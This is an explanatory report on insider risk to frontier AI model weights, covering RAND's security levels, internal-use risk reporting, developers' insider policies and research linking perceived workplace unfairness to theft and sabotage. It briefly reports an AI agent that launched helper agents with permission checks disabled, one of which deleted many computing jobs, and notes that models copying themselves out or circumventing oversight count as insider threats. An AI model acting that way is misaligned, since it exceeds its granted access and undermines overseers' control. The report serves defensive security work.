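# Perceived unfairness, grievance and insider risk to model weights at frontier AI developers

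## Model weights, insiders and who can reach the weights

A handful of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. Their employees and contractors can log in to the systems that hold a model, change how it trains, or use versions that the public never sees, all of which outside attackers find very hard to do. Insider risk is the chance that such a person harms the company, on purpose or not, multiplied by the size of the harm. One possible source of this risk is grievance, a person's belief that an identifiable party has wronged them, whether or not the belief is true. Employers have some influence over grievance through pay, credit, promotion and how they handle complaints, so fair treatment might protect a model somewhat as locks and logs do. Whether it does depends on how much grievance raises the risk across a workforce. People often confuse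 this with the separate question of whether employers can use grievance to identify the individual who will act.

### What a thief gets

An AI model is a large network of simple calculations, each of which multiplies its inputs by numbers called model weights. During training, software sets these numbers by running enormous amounts of text and other data through the network and repeatedly adjusting the weights to improve the outputs. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights and suitable computers can run the model and alter it.

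*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American policy research organization RAND, explains that model weights need strong protection because they contain the results of a developer's spending on computing, data and better methods. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief would avoid those costs, but would still have to learn the model's architecture (the layout of the network) and pay to run the model. The thief might infer the architecture from the weights, and RAND put the running cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words).

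Someone who steals the weights can also escape the developer's safeguards. A developer screens requests, watches for abuse and closes accounts through the service it builds around the weights, so these measures do not apply to a stolen copy. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a stolen copy keeps that training, but whoever holds the weights can remove it with a little further training. The developer cannot recall a stolen copy.

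The weights of a frontier model run to terabytes, which makes a copy slow to move and easier to notice. RAND points out that the architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorize and take with them.

### Who can reach the weights

An insider is anyone with authorized access, whether an employee, a contractor or a partner's staff. RAND considered five settings where a company must protect weights: training, research on trained models, internal use, the public service that answers customers' requests, and installations that a separate organization runs for itself. In these settings, engineers run the training and restart it when it fails, researchers modify finished models, other engineers keep the public service fast and available, and administrators manage storage and permissions. Where the computers belong to another firm, some of that firm's staff are also close to the weights.

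Few of these people need to be able to copy the weights. A researcher studying a model's behavior can send it questions, and one adapting it can submit new training data through software that doesn't expose the weights. RAND therefore recommended narrow interfaces like these, which let people work with the weights but make them hard to copy.

One of the sharper disputes among the 32 experts RAND interviewed was over how many people should have access to model weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a company cuts the number drastically, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. The chance of theft rises with the number of people who have access. If each person independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of stealing the weights in a given year, the chance of at least one theft among *n* people would be 1 − 0.9999ⁿ, or about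 0.3% for 30 people and 9.5% for 1,000. The 1 in 10,000 rate is only illustrative. The assumption of independence is also doubtful, partly because a single unpopular decision about pay or credit can create a shared grievance that raises the chance for a whole team at once.

### Four acts, and three kinds of insider

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) is a guide to how companies should account for the models they use in-house. It separates theft of the weights from two other things an insider can do.

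- **Sabotage of training and research.** An insider might corrupt the training code, poison the data that goes into the next model, or tamper with the tests that are supposed to catch problems. Delaney and colleagues warn that such damage can compound over time and may be hard to detect.
- **Misuse of an internal model.** Companies often run their most capable models internally for weeks or months before any release, and some staff use "helpful-only" variants, which lack the usual safety filters. An insider could turn one to a cyberattack or to work on a biological weapon without removing anything from the building.

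A fourth risk is the leaking of secrets other than weights, such as architecture, source code, training methods and unreleased plans. RAND acknowledged that these matter but left them out of its study.

A defense against one of these acts may do nothing against the others. Limiting how fast data can leave the network hinders someone trying to move terabytes, but not an engineer who memorizes secrets or a researcher who corrupts a dataset inside the network. Evidence about the motive for one act may likewise not apply to another. A finding that resentful employees leak more would not by itself show that they steal weights more, because an employee who wants to embarrass the company can talk to a journalist without any special access.

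Insiders also differ in intent. A malicious insider intends to do harm or profit from it. A careless one breaks a rule or misses a danger without wishing anyone ill. A security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes an employee whose AI agent, on an open-ended task, started helper agents with permission checks switched off, one of which deleted many computing jobs. A coerced insider acts under someone else's pressure. RAND listed extortion as one way to reach weights through people, along with bribery and placing a recruit among a company's job candidates.

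Grievance is most relevant to malicious insiders. It may also contribute to carelessness, if people who have stopped caring about their employer also stop caring about its rules. It has little to do with insiders coerced by threats to their families, or with agents who joined the company to spy on it. Bribery falls somewhere in between, because it only works on people willing to take a bribe, and grievance could make them more willing.

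### RAND's attacker classes and security levels

RAND sorted attackers by their resources and skill into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. It matched each class with a security level, SL1 to SL5, which describes the protection a system needs to stop attackers of that class. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Measures that bear on insiders |
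|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs and untargeted attacks | Basic security training, access logs |
| SL2 | OC2: professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Regular training and logging, but insiders remain outside the threat model |
| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Fewer people with access, copy-resistant interfaces, approval by more than one person, an insider threat program |
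| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | An advanced insider threat program, occasional integrity tests of employees |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervised physical access for everyone, a completely isolated network for most copies of the weights |

RAND puts disgruntled employees in the same class as international crime syndicates because robust defense against either takes a comparable investment, although the measures only partly overlap. As a result, a company at SL2 may do everything that good industry practice demands and still have no real defense against its own staff. RAND called insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. Its experts disagreed widely about how feasible it is to reach the weights through people, but they generally agreed that insiders are a significant source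 of risk.

RAND's personnel headings are training, filtering and monitoring, with personal protection for key people added at SL5. None concerns how the employer treats its staff. RAND uses "disgruntled" to describe an attacker, and its recommendations deal with what that attacker can access.

The scheme dates from 2024, when RAND judged SL5 out of reach and expected companies to need help from national security agencies to achieve it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, still uses SL4 as the rough security standard for its most demanding thresholds.

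### Means, motive and opportunity

Delaney and colleagues want a developer to make a "safety case", a structured argument from evidence that using a model internally is acceptably safe. They group the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. Means are the skills and tools a person would need to do harm, including any help from the model itself. Motive is the inclination to do it. Opportunity is the chance to do it undetected, given the permissions and monitoring in place. Harm requires all three, so a developer can make the case by showing that any one is absent, but Delaney and colleagues want evidence on each in case one argument fails.

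A company can measure both an insider's means and their opportunity. The evidence on means consists largely of tests of how much an internal model adds to what anyone could do with public models. The evidence on opportunity includes counts of people at each access tier, monitoring records, and mock attacks in which testers play the insider.

Motive is harder to assess, and Delaney and colleagues request only a few kinds of evidence about it. They ask for a summary of background checks before hiring for high-risk roles, instances in which staff broke security rules, and a description of how the company flags and handles people whose behavior causes concern, with aggregate numbers where the law allows. They count thorough vetting, few flagged individuals and strong deterrence as reassuring. But a low number of flags may mean either that employees are content or that the process detects little.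 All of this evidence concerns people whom the company has screened, caught or come to suspect. Delaney and colleagues list "personal grievances" first among the reasons an insider might go rogue, but they request no evidence about pay disputes, complaints and how they ended, or whether employees think the company deals with them fairly.

The paper applies the same three categories to AI models. It treats welfare assessments that link the intensity of a model's negative "functional emotions" to undesirable behavior as evidence about the model's motives, but it proposes no equivalent for staff.

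Leaving perceived unfairness out of the guide is defensible, because regulators need evidence they can check and a company could easily use a morale survey to make itself look good. Whether the omission matters depends on whether perceived unfairness predicts serious harm, which the guide does not examine. Outsiders will find it hard to learn what companies report, because Delaney and colleagues recommend that the section on insiders go to regulators in a confidential annex, for fear that malicious insiders would use it as a manual.

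### What developers say they defend against

Anthropic has been the most explicit about which insiders its security standard excludes, and it has widened that exclusion over time. Its ASL-3 ("AI Safety Level 3") standard covers models that could meaningfully help people planning catastrophic harm. Until May 2025, the standard expressly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". That month, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state was behind them. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic repeated the exclusion, explaining that stopping such people would take security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved".

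Anthropic's use of "sophisticated" is misleading because it covers any insider who has persistent access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process model weights, regardless of skill or foreign backing. An ordinary engineer with the right permissions and a grudge qualifies. ASL-3's exclusion of sophisticated insiders therefore covers most of the employees whose grievances would matter for the theft of weights. RAND's SL3, despite its similar name, differs from ASL-3 on this group, since it should stop a disgruntled employee.

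According to a security blogger's summary of Anthropic's August 2026 report, the company acknowledged that it could not yet stop sophisticated insiders or state attackers with novel methods, and said that no other frontier developer could either.

Anthropic's recommendations for the industry go much further than its own defenses. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in effect since July 2026 and still current in early December, sets out what all developers should do once AI dramatically accelerates AI research. They should be able to argue that even malicious insiders with the highest access would get no significant help toward causing a catastrophe. The controls should bind everyone, "up to and including the company's CEO". Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally. It plans to log all of its critical development work and have AI search the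 logs for, among other things, worrying behavior by staff.

Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic declared the threshold met in a securities filing of November 10, 2026, based on the progress it expects rather than what it has observed in current models. The recommendation about insiders therefore now applies, about three months after the company described the employees closest to the weights as beyond its defenses.

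OpenAI and Google DeepMind have been less specific than Anthropic. Delaney and colleagues quote OpenAI's goal, in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, of having safeguards that withstand malicious actors "either internal or external". This goal does not distinguish, as Anthropic does, between insiders the company can stop and those it cannot. The passage they cite from Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 covers internal models that might undermine human control, not staff.

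### Legal duties

The European Union comes closest to explicitly requiring developers to guard against insiders. Companies can voluntarily sign its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code commits signatories to "protect against insider threats", including from models that copy themselves out of the developer's systems or commit sabotage, so "insider" covers AI models as well as employees. Signatories must also describe all their security measures to the European AI Office. A developer that declines to sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act.

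California's SB 53 requires a frontier developer to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. The example in the text is a model that circumvents oversight, but the wording would also cover an employee who misused an internal model to cause a catastrophe. The developer must report on these risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. New York's RAISE Act has substantially the same text. As Delaney and colleagues observe, both states require a company to describe its plan and follow it, but neither sets a minimum for what the plan must contain. A developer could meet the internal-use duty with access controls alone, or could add measures on how it treats its staff.

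## What makes people judge an employer unfair

A developer that hopes to lower insider risk by treating its staff well has to know what they consider unfair. Psychologists use the term organizational justice for how fair employees perceive their employer to be. Employees can still see a company as unfair even if its pay scale would satisfy any outside auditor. *Organizational Justice* (Colquitt, 2012), a review of the field, points to hundreds of studies in which people's ratings of fairness were distinct from their ratings of how favorable or satisfying an outcome was. In many of them, the fairness ratings helped explain trust in management, commitment and counterproductive work behavior (deliberate acts that harm the employer or colleagues, from idling to sabotage) beyond what satisfaction explained.

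### Comparing one's pay with someone else's

Early research dealt only with distributive justice, the perceived fairness of outcomes such as pay, equity, credit and resources. J. Stacy Adams, a researcher at General Electric, developed the best-known theory of distributive justice. In *Toward an Understanding of Inequity* (1963), he described a job as an exchange. Employees contribute what Adams called inputs, such as effort, skill, experience and anything else they think deserves a return, and receive outcomes, including pay, status and interesting work.

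Employees decide for themselves what belongs on each list. Adams gives the example of Paris-born bank clerks who worked beside clerks from the provinces, doing the same work for the same wages. The Parisians were dissatisfied because they thought a Parisian upbringing deserved extra pay. The bank's management knew where everyone came from but did not consider it relevant.

In 1965, Adams expressed the comparison as a ratio. People feel that an exchange is fair when

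own outcomes ÷ own inputs = the other person's outcomes ÷ the other person's inputs

and feel inequity when the two sides differ.

Suppose two engineers at an AI developer, Lena and Omar, do the same work equally well. Each earns a salary of $400,000 and received $1 million in shares on joining, vesting equally over four years. Lena joined when the share price was $10, so she got 100,000 shares. Omar joined later, at $80, and got 12,500. If the price stays at $80, Lena's shares bring her $2 million a year and Omar's bring him $250,000, for total annual pay of $2.4 million and $650,000. If each contributes 100 units of input, Lena's ratio of pay to input is $24,000 per unit and Omar's is $6,500. Omar would have to believe that Lena contributes about 369 units to his 100 to find this fair.

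Lena may believe something similar. She joined when the company was more likely to fail, and she may count that risk as an input. Omar may not count it, just as the bank did not count a Parisian upbringing. The company can say that it gave them both the same grant.

Whether Omar thinks his pay is fair also depends on whom he compares himself with. He makes 27% of what Lena makes, but five times the $130,000 that a friend makes doing similar work at a university. Adams also allowed for comparisons with oneself. Omar may feel well paid if he made $500,000 in his last job, but underpaid if he expected to be making $1 million by now. Someone with a very large income can therefore sincerely feel underpaid, and a raise may do little to change Omar's view if Lena gets one too.

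Adams assumed that people usually compare themselves with a co-worker, since they tend to choose others who resemble them, but he left the question of how they choose to other researchers. Without an answer, grievances are harder to predict, because an employer can look up what Omar and Lena earn but not whether Omar compares his pay with Lena's, his friend's or an offer he turned down.

According to Adams, inequity is worse when inputs and outcomes are both out of line, so Omar would feel worse if he thought Lena worked less hard than he did. The theory also covers overpayment, so Lena should feel some inequity too, though Adams expected people to tolerate more overpayment than underpayment by putting it down to good fortune. He cited Elliott Jaques's observations of British workers around 1960. Those who earned 10% less than the fair level showed "an active sense of grievance" and wanted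 to complain, change jobs or take action. Those who earned 10 to 15% more felt preferentially treated, with some underlying unease. Adams conceded that there was no direct, reliable evidence on where the thresholds for underpayment and overpayment lie, and Jaques's percentages may not carry over to people whose income moves with a share price.

Adams also hypothesized that when a gap is small, people reweigh the inputs and outcomes to make it look even smaller. Beyond some point, they reweigh them to make the gap look larger, which gives them more reason to act. If he was right, employees will explain away many modest differences in pay and then react sharply to one that is somewhat larger.

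Proportional reward is one of several standards of fairness. Colquitt notes that people can consider equal shares fair when the aim is group harmony, and allocation by need fair when the aim is personal welfare. A research team might want bonuses to depend on contribution but expect everyone's name on the paper. Standards also vary between countries. Adams cited a study of Japanese factories in the 1950s, where pay depended largely on age, education, length of service and family size, and very little on output.

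### Procedures and personal treatment

Employees judge how fairly an employer makes decisions as well as how fair the results are. Psychologists call the fairness of the process procedural justice, an idea that came from research on legal disputes. John Thibaut and Laurens Walker argued in 1975 that disputants judge the fairness of both the courtroom procedures and the verdict. They distinguished "process control", the chance to present one's case before the decision, from "decision control", a say in the decision itself. An engineer who can put the case for a promotion to a committee, but has no vote, has only process control. Thibaut and Walker thought that process control was what made procedures seem fair.

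In 1980, Gerald Leventhal and two colleagues widened the idea to cover decisions about pay and other resources. *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions* (Brockner and Wiesenfeld, 1996) lists the six rules that Leventhal thought a fair procedure must follow. The breaches in the table are invented examples in which a company decides who gets extra shares.

| Rule | What it requires | Example of a breach |
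|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Apply the same procedure to everyone, every time | Publications count for one team and not for another |
| Bias suppression | Keep the deciders' self-interest out of it | A manager rewards people who worked on the manager's own project |
| Accuracy | Rely on correct information | The committee credits a result to the wrong engineer |
| Correctability | Provide a way to change a wrong decision | Nobody will hear an appeal |
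| Representativeness | Take account of everyone the decision affects | Only research leads are consulted, though infrastructure staff are also eligible |
| Ethicality | Respect moral standards | A manager uses private medical information to judge someone's commitment |

Following these rules costs far less than matching Lena's shares, which is one reason employers find procedural justice attractive. But even when a company follows all six, a manager can still deliver the decision with contempt.

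In a 1986 study of recruitment, Robert Bies and Joseph Moag called fairness in personal treatment "interactional justice". Jerald Greenberg later divided it into interpersonal justice, which concerns respect, and informational justice, which concerns honest and adequate explanation. A manager can show one without the other, for example by being kind to an employee while inventing a reason for their small grant, or by giving the true reason rudely.

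Researchers argued for much of the 1990s over whether personal treatment was separate from procedure. This was hard to settle partly because, in one widely used questionnaire, some of the items on personal treatment were about procedure. In 2001, Colquitt published a measure with separate questions on distributive, procedural, interpersonal and informational justice. He tested it on two independent samples, and a model with four dimensions fitted the answers significantly better than models with one, two or three. Researchers still use these four dimensions, often together with a single overall judgment of fairness, as Matta and Frank (2024) do.

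The dimensions are distinct but overlap considerably. In studies that use Colquitt's measure, scores for distributive and procedural justice typically have a correlation of 0.5 to 0.6, and scores for procedural and informational justice 0.6 to 0.7. Someone who thinks the pay is unfair will therefore often think the process is unfair too, and a staff survey may not show which complaint came first. Colquitt warns that the overlap also makes estimates of each dimension's separate effect vary from one study to the next.

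Employees also judge a supervisor's fairness separately from the organization's. Colquitt reviewed three studies that measured both, along with "citizenship behavior", meaning helpful acts beyond the job description. In all three, the supervisor's fairness predicted helpfulness toward the organization better than the organization's own fairness did. Even a well-designed company-wide pay process may have little effect in a team whose manager treats people badly.

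### When a bad outcome turns into resentment

Robert Folger proposed "referent cognitions theory" to explain why people who dislike a decision do not always resent whoever made it. He argued that they feel resentment only when they can easily imagine a much better outcome than the one they got and the procedure seems unfair, so that nothing justifies the worse outcome.

Folger and colleagues tested this in 1983 on 60 undergraduates, all of whom did badly after the experimenters changed the rules. Half believed they would have done better under the old rules, and the other half believed they would have done just as badly. Some in each half heard a good explanation for the change and others did not. Anger and resentment depended on both factors together, and were strongest among students who thought they would have done better under the old rules and had heard no good explanation for the change.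 Omar can easily imagine having joined a year earlier. By Folger's reasoning, how much he resents Lena's shares depends on whether he also thinks the company sets grants arbitrarily.

Brockner and Wiesenfeld found the same pattern when they brought together results from 45 independent samples. The settings included layoffs, pay freezes, a smoking ban, drug testing and court arbitration, mostly in the United States but also in Germany, Hong Kong and the Netherlands. A simple equation describes the pattern:

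reaction = a + bO + cP − dOP

Here O is 1 for a good outcome and 0 for a bad one, P is 1 for a fair procedure and 0 for an unfair one, and a higher number means a more favorable reaction. A fair procedure improves the reaction by c when the outcome is bad, but by only c − d when it is good. People care less about how a decision was made when they get what they want, and they react worst when a bad outcome comes from an unfair procedure.

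The pattern is impressively consistent across such different settings, but the review is better evidence that it exists than of how strong it is. Brockner and Wiesenfeld did not use a meta-analysis to pool the results into one estimate of its size, because the studies measured such different reactions. Instead, they mostly counted which studies found a significant interaction. Some of those studies found it in only a few of the combinations they tested, such as five of 18 in a study of 79 disciplined employees. Several other studies found no interaction, and a few found the opposite. Most of the studies measured attitudes such as commitment and trust, but a few measured theft or other misconduct.

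Researchers also disagree about why the pattern occurs. One explanation is that people put up with a bad outcome out of self-interest, because a fair procedure leads them to expect better ones later. This fits poorly with two of the samples, which consisted of people the employer had already laid off. They had little to expect from the company, yet the fairness of the process still affected how strongly they reacted to the outcome. Folger's account, in which an unfair procedure removes the justification for a loss, fits these samples better. The difference matters for departing staff, who may still have access or know valuable secrets. If self-interest were the whole explanation, treating them considerately as they left would do little to reduce their resentment.

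The pattern tends to reverse when researchers ask people about themselves. A bad result can hurt people's self-esteem more when the procedure was fair, because they have a harder time blaming anyone else. Fair procedures may therefore protect the employer by shifting some of the blame to the employee, without making the employee any happier.

### Unwritten promises

People also judge an employer by what they think it promised. Denise Rousseau developed the idea of the psychological contract. QIC-WD's *Psychological Contract Breach* quotes a definition of it as "individual beliefs, shaped by the organization", about the terms of the exchange between employee and employer. These beliefs need not match anything in writing. If a recruiter tells a researcher that computing power "won't be a problem", the researcher may take this as a promise even though the company considers it a pleasantry. A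 breach occurs when an employee perceives that the employer has failed to deliver what it promised.

Morrison and Robinson (1997), in *When employees feel betrayed*, use "violation" for the anger and sense of betrayal that often follow a breach. *The development of psychological contract breach and violation* surveyed 147 managers just before they started a new job and again 18 months later. Those who perceived a breach felt more violated when they both thought the employer had broken its word on purpose and felt unfairly treated in the process. As with Folger's students, the reaction did not depend on the loss alone.

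The same study found that managers were more likely to perceive a breach if they had little contact with the organization before being hired, had no formal induction, or had many other job options when they accepted. Sought-after AI researchers often have many options. An employer that hires them in a hurry may create expectations it does not know about.

Psychologists distinguish three kinds of promise an employer can make. Transactional promises concern things like pay, and relational promises concern things like job security and career development. Thompson and Bunderson (2003), in *Violations of principle*, proposed the third kind, ideological promises, in which the employer commits itself to a cause. A hospital that treats its doctors well can still break such a promise by neglecting public health. AI developers that recruit people with a mission of making AI safe or beneficial give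 them reason to believe they have been made an ideological promise.

### What counts as a grievance

Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1981), in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, describe three stages by which a bad experience becomes a dispute. In naming, people recognize that something has injured them. In blaming, they hold someone responsible, and the injury becomes a grievance. In claiming, they demand a remedy. *Social Psychology and the Emergence of Disputes* adds that blaming includes believing that whoever is responsible is obliged to put things right.

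A grievance is a belief that one has been wronged, so new information can sometimes end it. If Omar thinks his manager blocked his promotion when the budget had actually run out, evidence about the budget might end his grievance. Many people with a grievance blame someone but never complain, so a company that counts complaints will miss them.

Low job satisfaction does not in itself involve blame. An engineer may find the work dull and the commute long without thinking that anyone has done anything wrong. That engineer may well leave, but has no grievance to retaliate over. Someone can also have a grievance and like the job. For example, a researcher may love the work but believe that a colleague stole credit for it.

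Disgruntlement is a lasting resentment of the employer, and in case studies it is usually a label that investigators apply afterward. Grievances can cause it, so *Understanding and Addressing Workplace Disgruntlement through the Application of Organisational Justice* examines a case of computer sabotage for the kinds of unfairness involved. But a grievance may pass in a week without causing disgruntlement. A person may also become bitter for reasons unrelated to the employer, so the label "disgruntled" does not necessarily mean that the employee felt wronged.

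Greed is harder to separate from grievance, because greedy people also say they deserve more. Equity theory suggests a test, at least in principle. Suppose the company cut Lena's shares to match Omar's and gave him nothing. If Omar has a grievance about the difference, this should relieve at least part of it, while a merely greedy Omar would gain nothing. Jaques thought the workers he observed were not simply out for as much as they could get, and wanted just as strongly to earn "the right amount" relative to others. But nobody can run the test on a thief after the theft. Brockner and Wiesenfeld note that people often overestimate their own contributions, so even an honest account of being underpaid may rest on an exaggerated view of one's work. A thief could also easily invent a grievance, since it sounds better than greed.

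A moral objection concerns harm to other people. A researcher may have good pay, a respectful manager and a fair hearing whenever she asks for one, and still believe that the company is endangering the public. She could rate the company highly on all four dimensions of justice, and she has no grievance in the sense used here. If she joined because the company promised to put safety first, she may also perceive an ideological breach, but the main victims are still the public.

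Earlier meta-analyses had linked broken promises about pay and careers to deviance, withdrawal and poor performance. In *Serving the cause when my organization does not*, Deng, Coyle-Shapiro and colleagues (2022) surveyed 362 medical professionals and 129 of their supervisors about a hospital's failure to live up to its cause. They found that staff who perceived such a failure brooded on it, which led them to reaffirm their own values, then to do more for the people the hospital served and to improve their professional skills. The effect was stronger in staff who identified more closely with their profession.

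That is only partly reassuring for an AI developer. A doctor who works harder out of loyalty to patients also helps the hospital. A researcher who wants to protect the public from her employer's model might do more safety research, but she might instead resign, contact a regulator or leak documents. The hospital study did not set out to measure acts like these, which the researcher might consider constructive but the company would not. Better pay would not answer her objection, and she might see it as an attempt to buy her silence.

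If she raises the concern and her manager ridicules it, or if she loses a promotion soon afterward and suspects a connection, she now believes that the company has wronged her as well as the public. An apology or a fair appeal might settle the complaint about her own treatment, but it would not resolve her original objection.

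## Does unfair treatment lead to theft, sabotage or computer abuse?

Someone can resent an employer for years and never do it any harm. The claim that unfair treatment endangers model weights therefore depends on a chain of four steps:

1. Unfair treatment makes employees resent the employer.
2. Resentment makes some of them want to retaliate.
3. Some of that retaliation is serious.
4. Serious retaliation can extend to the employer's most valuable secrets.

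Psychologists have plenty of evidence on resentment and minor retaliation, much less on serious retaliation, and almost none on the theft of an employer's most valuable secrets.

### From unfairness to bad feeling, and from bad feeling to harm

Folger's students were angriest when a rule change left them worse off and nobody explained it well, which is direct evidence that unfairness causes resentment. Surveys of employees are consistent with this. *Justice at the Millennium, a Decade Later* (Colquitt, Scott and colleagues, 2013), a meta-analysis that combined results from 493 independent samples, found that employees who thought their employer less fair reported more negative emotion. The correlations ran from −0.23 for informational justice to −0.32 for distributive justice, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. These figures cover negative emotion in general,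 not only resentment of the employer.

It is less clear whether unfairness leads to misconduct by making people feel bad. If it did, the link between unfairness and misconduct should mostly disappear once researchers account for feelings. *Counterproductive Work Behaviors, Justice, and Affect* (Cochran, 2014), a master's thesis, tested this in a meta-analysis that separated theft and sabotage from milder misconduct. Unfairness and negative feelings were both associated with more misconduct, but whether feelings explained the effect of unfairness depended on the kind of unfairness and the kind of act. Some people may steal calmly because they think their employer owes them something.

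### A pay cut in three factories

The best-known evidence that unfairness leads to theft comes from a manufacturer that lost two large contracts. *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity* (Greenberg, 1990) followed three of the company's plants in the American Midwest, which made small mechanical parts, mostly for the aerospace and car industries, for 30 weeks. To avoid layoffs, the company cut everyone's pay by 15% for ten weeks at two of the plants. The third plant had not lost any work, so pay there stayed the same.

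Greenberg chose at random which of the two plants would get a good explanation. At Plant A, the company president held a 90-minute meeting, showed charts of the company's cash flow, said the cut would apply to everyone, and spent about an hour answering questions, expressing regret with each answer. At Plant B, a vice president held a 15-minute meeting, blamed the lost contracts without apologizing, and offered to take one or two questions before leaving to catch a plane.

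Staff from headquarters, who did not know what Greenberg expected to find, measured theft every week as the percentage of inventory, such as tools and supplies, that had disappeared without a legitimate reason. Every two weeks, workers rated the fairness of their pay on a scale from 20 to 90.

| | Plant A: pay cut, good explanation | Plant B: pay cut, poor explanation | Plant C: no pay cut |
|---|---|---|---|
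| Theft rate during the cut | 5.7% | 8.9% | 3.7% |
| Fairness of pay before the cut | 61.2 | 56.9 | 61.3 |
| Fairness of pay during the cut | 59.6 | 40.2 | 61.0 |
| Fairness of pay after the cut | 56.0 | 57.4 | 58.0 |
| Resignations during the cut | 1 | 12 | 0 |

Theft rates at the three plants did not differ significantly before or after the pay cut. During the cut, the rate at Plant B was 2.4 times the rate at Plant C. Plant A's rate also exceeded Plant C's, but by about three-fifths less than Plant B's did, although workers at Plants A and B had lost the same share of their pay. Twelve people resigned from Plant B, equal to 23% of its remaining workers.

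Theft rose significantly at Plant A even though workers there thought their pay almost as fair during the cut as before it. This does not fit well with the idea that perceived unfairness caused the theft. The questionnaire may have missed some of their resentment, or they may have stolen partly because they were short of money. But a shortage of money cannot easily explain the difference in theft between Plants A and B, which matters more to an employer deciding how to break bad news.

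The study's main weakness is that each treatment had only one plant. Anything else that set Plant B apart, such as a more relaxed attitude to stealing, could have produced some of the difference, as Greenberg acknowledged. He also could not say which part of the good explanation worked, because Plant A got more information, more remorse and a more senior speaker together. Since the theft figures were for whole plants, nobody knows who stole, or whether the people who resigned took things when they left.

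Greenberg also could not tell whether the workers wanted what they took or wanted the company to lose it. A worker who steals to make up for lost pay has a reason to stop once they have recovered it, but one who wants to hurt the company doesn't.

Greenberg (1993) tested this question in a laboratory in *Stealing in the Name of Justice*. According to 1cademy's *Greenberg's (1993) Study on Procedural Justice and Employee Theft*, a short summary for psychology students, he paid students for a task and gave them either a curt, uninformative explanation of the pay rate or an extensive one. Those who got the curt explanation were more likely to take more money than he had told them they deserved. This makes it less likely that some peculiarity of Plant B caused the difference between the factories, though students taking a little extra money after an experiment is very different from employees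 stealing from a company.

Ohio State University's *Nearly Any Employee May Be Willing To Steal From Their Companies* (2002) describes Greenberg's later study of office workers at a large financial services firm, who took part in an after-hours project for very low pay and then had the chance to steal a small amount of money. Many people with an ordinary sense of duty to follow society's rules were willing to take it. The study suggested that nearly anyone might steal from an employer in some circumstances, unless the company makes clear that theft is unethical.

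Unfair pay does not always predict theft. *Correlates of Employee Theft* surveyed staff at 18 fast-food restaurants with a theft problem and asked about the theft they had observed. Their views on how fair procedures were and how deviant theft was helped to predict it. Their job satisfaction and their views on the fairness of pay and personal treatment did not.

### Getting even in small ways

Employees can retaliate in many ways besides theft. Skarlicki and Folger (1997), in *Retaliation in the Workplace*, asked two groups of factory workers in the south-central United States to describe acts of retaliation they had seen. Both groups described 17 of the same acts. A few were fairly serious, such as deliberately damaging equipment or taking supplies home, but others included gossiping about the boss, taking long coffee breaks and giving a coworker the silent treatment.

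Skarlicki and Folger then had other workers at the plant rate how often a colleague on the same shift had done each of these things in the past month. The workers being rated separately reported how fairly the company treated them. Among 167 workers, overall retaliation correlated with the perceived fairness of pay (−0.44), procedures (−0.53) and supervisors' personal treatment (−0.54). Because different people gave the two sets of ratings, these correlations could not have come from gloomy workers answering every question negatively.

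Workers who thought their pay was unfair retaliated more only when they also thought that both the procedures and their supervisor's treatment of them were poor. If either was good, the fairness of pay made no significant difference. Brockner and Wiesenfeld had found that people react less strongly to a bad outcome when the procedure is fair. In this study, a respectful supervisor seemed to have the same effect even when the procedure was unfair.

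Skarlicki and Folger combined the 17 acts into one score because theft and sabotage are too rare to study well on their own. The score can't show whether unfairness predicts deliberate damage as strongly as it predicts gossip. They also conceded that nobody can observe intent. A worker who calls in sick when well may be retaliating or may just want a day off.

*Sabotage in the workplace* (Ambrose, Seabright and Schminke, 2002) analyzed first-person accounts of sabotage and found that injustice was the most common cause. People who objected to how they were personally treated were more likely to want to retaliate, while those who objected to an outcome such as pay were more likely to want to restore fairness. Each kind of injustice added to the severity of the sabotage. This is some of the best evidence that unfairness can lead to more than petty misconduct.

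But such accounts include only people who committed sabotage, so we can't infer from them how often aggrieved employees do so. Even if every saboteur had a grievance, only one aggrieved employee in a thousand might commit sabotage. Saboteurs also have a reason to say that their employer deserved it.

Saboteurs in the 2002 study generally targeted whoever they held responsible, especially if that was the organization. *Getting Even for Customer Mistreatment* (Skarlicki, van Jaarsveld and Walker, 2008) similarly found that, among 358 customer service workers, those whom customers treated disrespectfully were more likely to sabotage customers, and that unfairness inside the company did not account for this. An engineer who blames one manager may therefore prefer to damage that manager's project or reputation, while stealing the weights makes more sense as revenge for someone who blames the whole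 company.

### How strong the link is

Averaged over many studies, the link between unfairness and misconduct is much weaker than it was in Skarlicki and Folger's factory. Colquitt and colleagues' 2013 meta-analysis gives these correlations with counterproductive work behavior:

| Kind of justice | Correlation | Samples | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural | −0.23 | 30 | 6,455 |
| Distributive | −0.22 | 24 | 5,112 |
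| Interpersonal | −0.20 | 10 | 2,043 |
| Informational | −0.23 | 9 | 1,974 |

Correcting for imprecise questionnaires makes the correlations slightly stronger, between −0.24 and −0.29. Their strength also varies considerably between settings. For procedural justice, Colquitt and colleagues estimated that the corrected correlation lies between −0.09 and −0.47 in 80% of settings.

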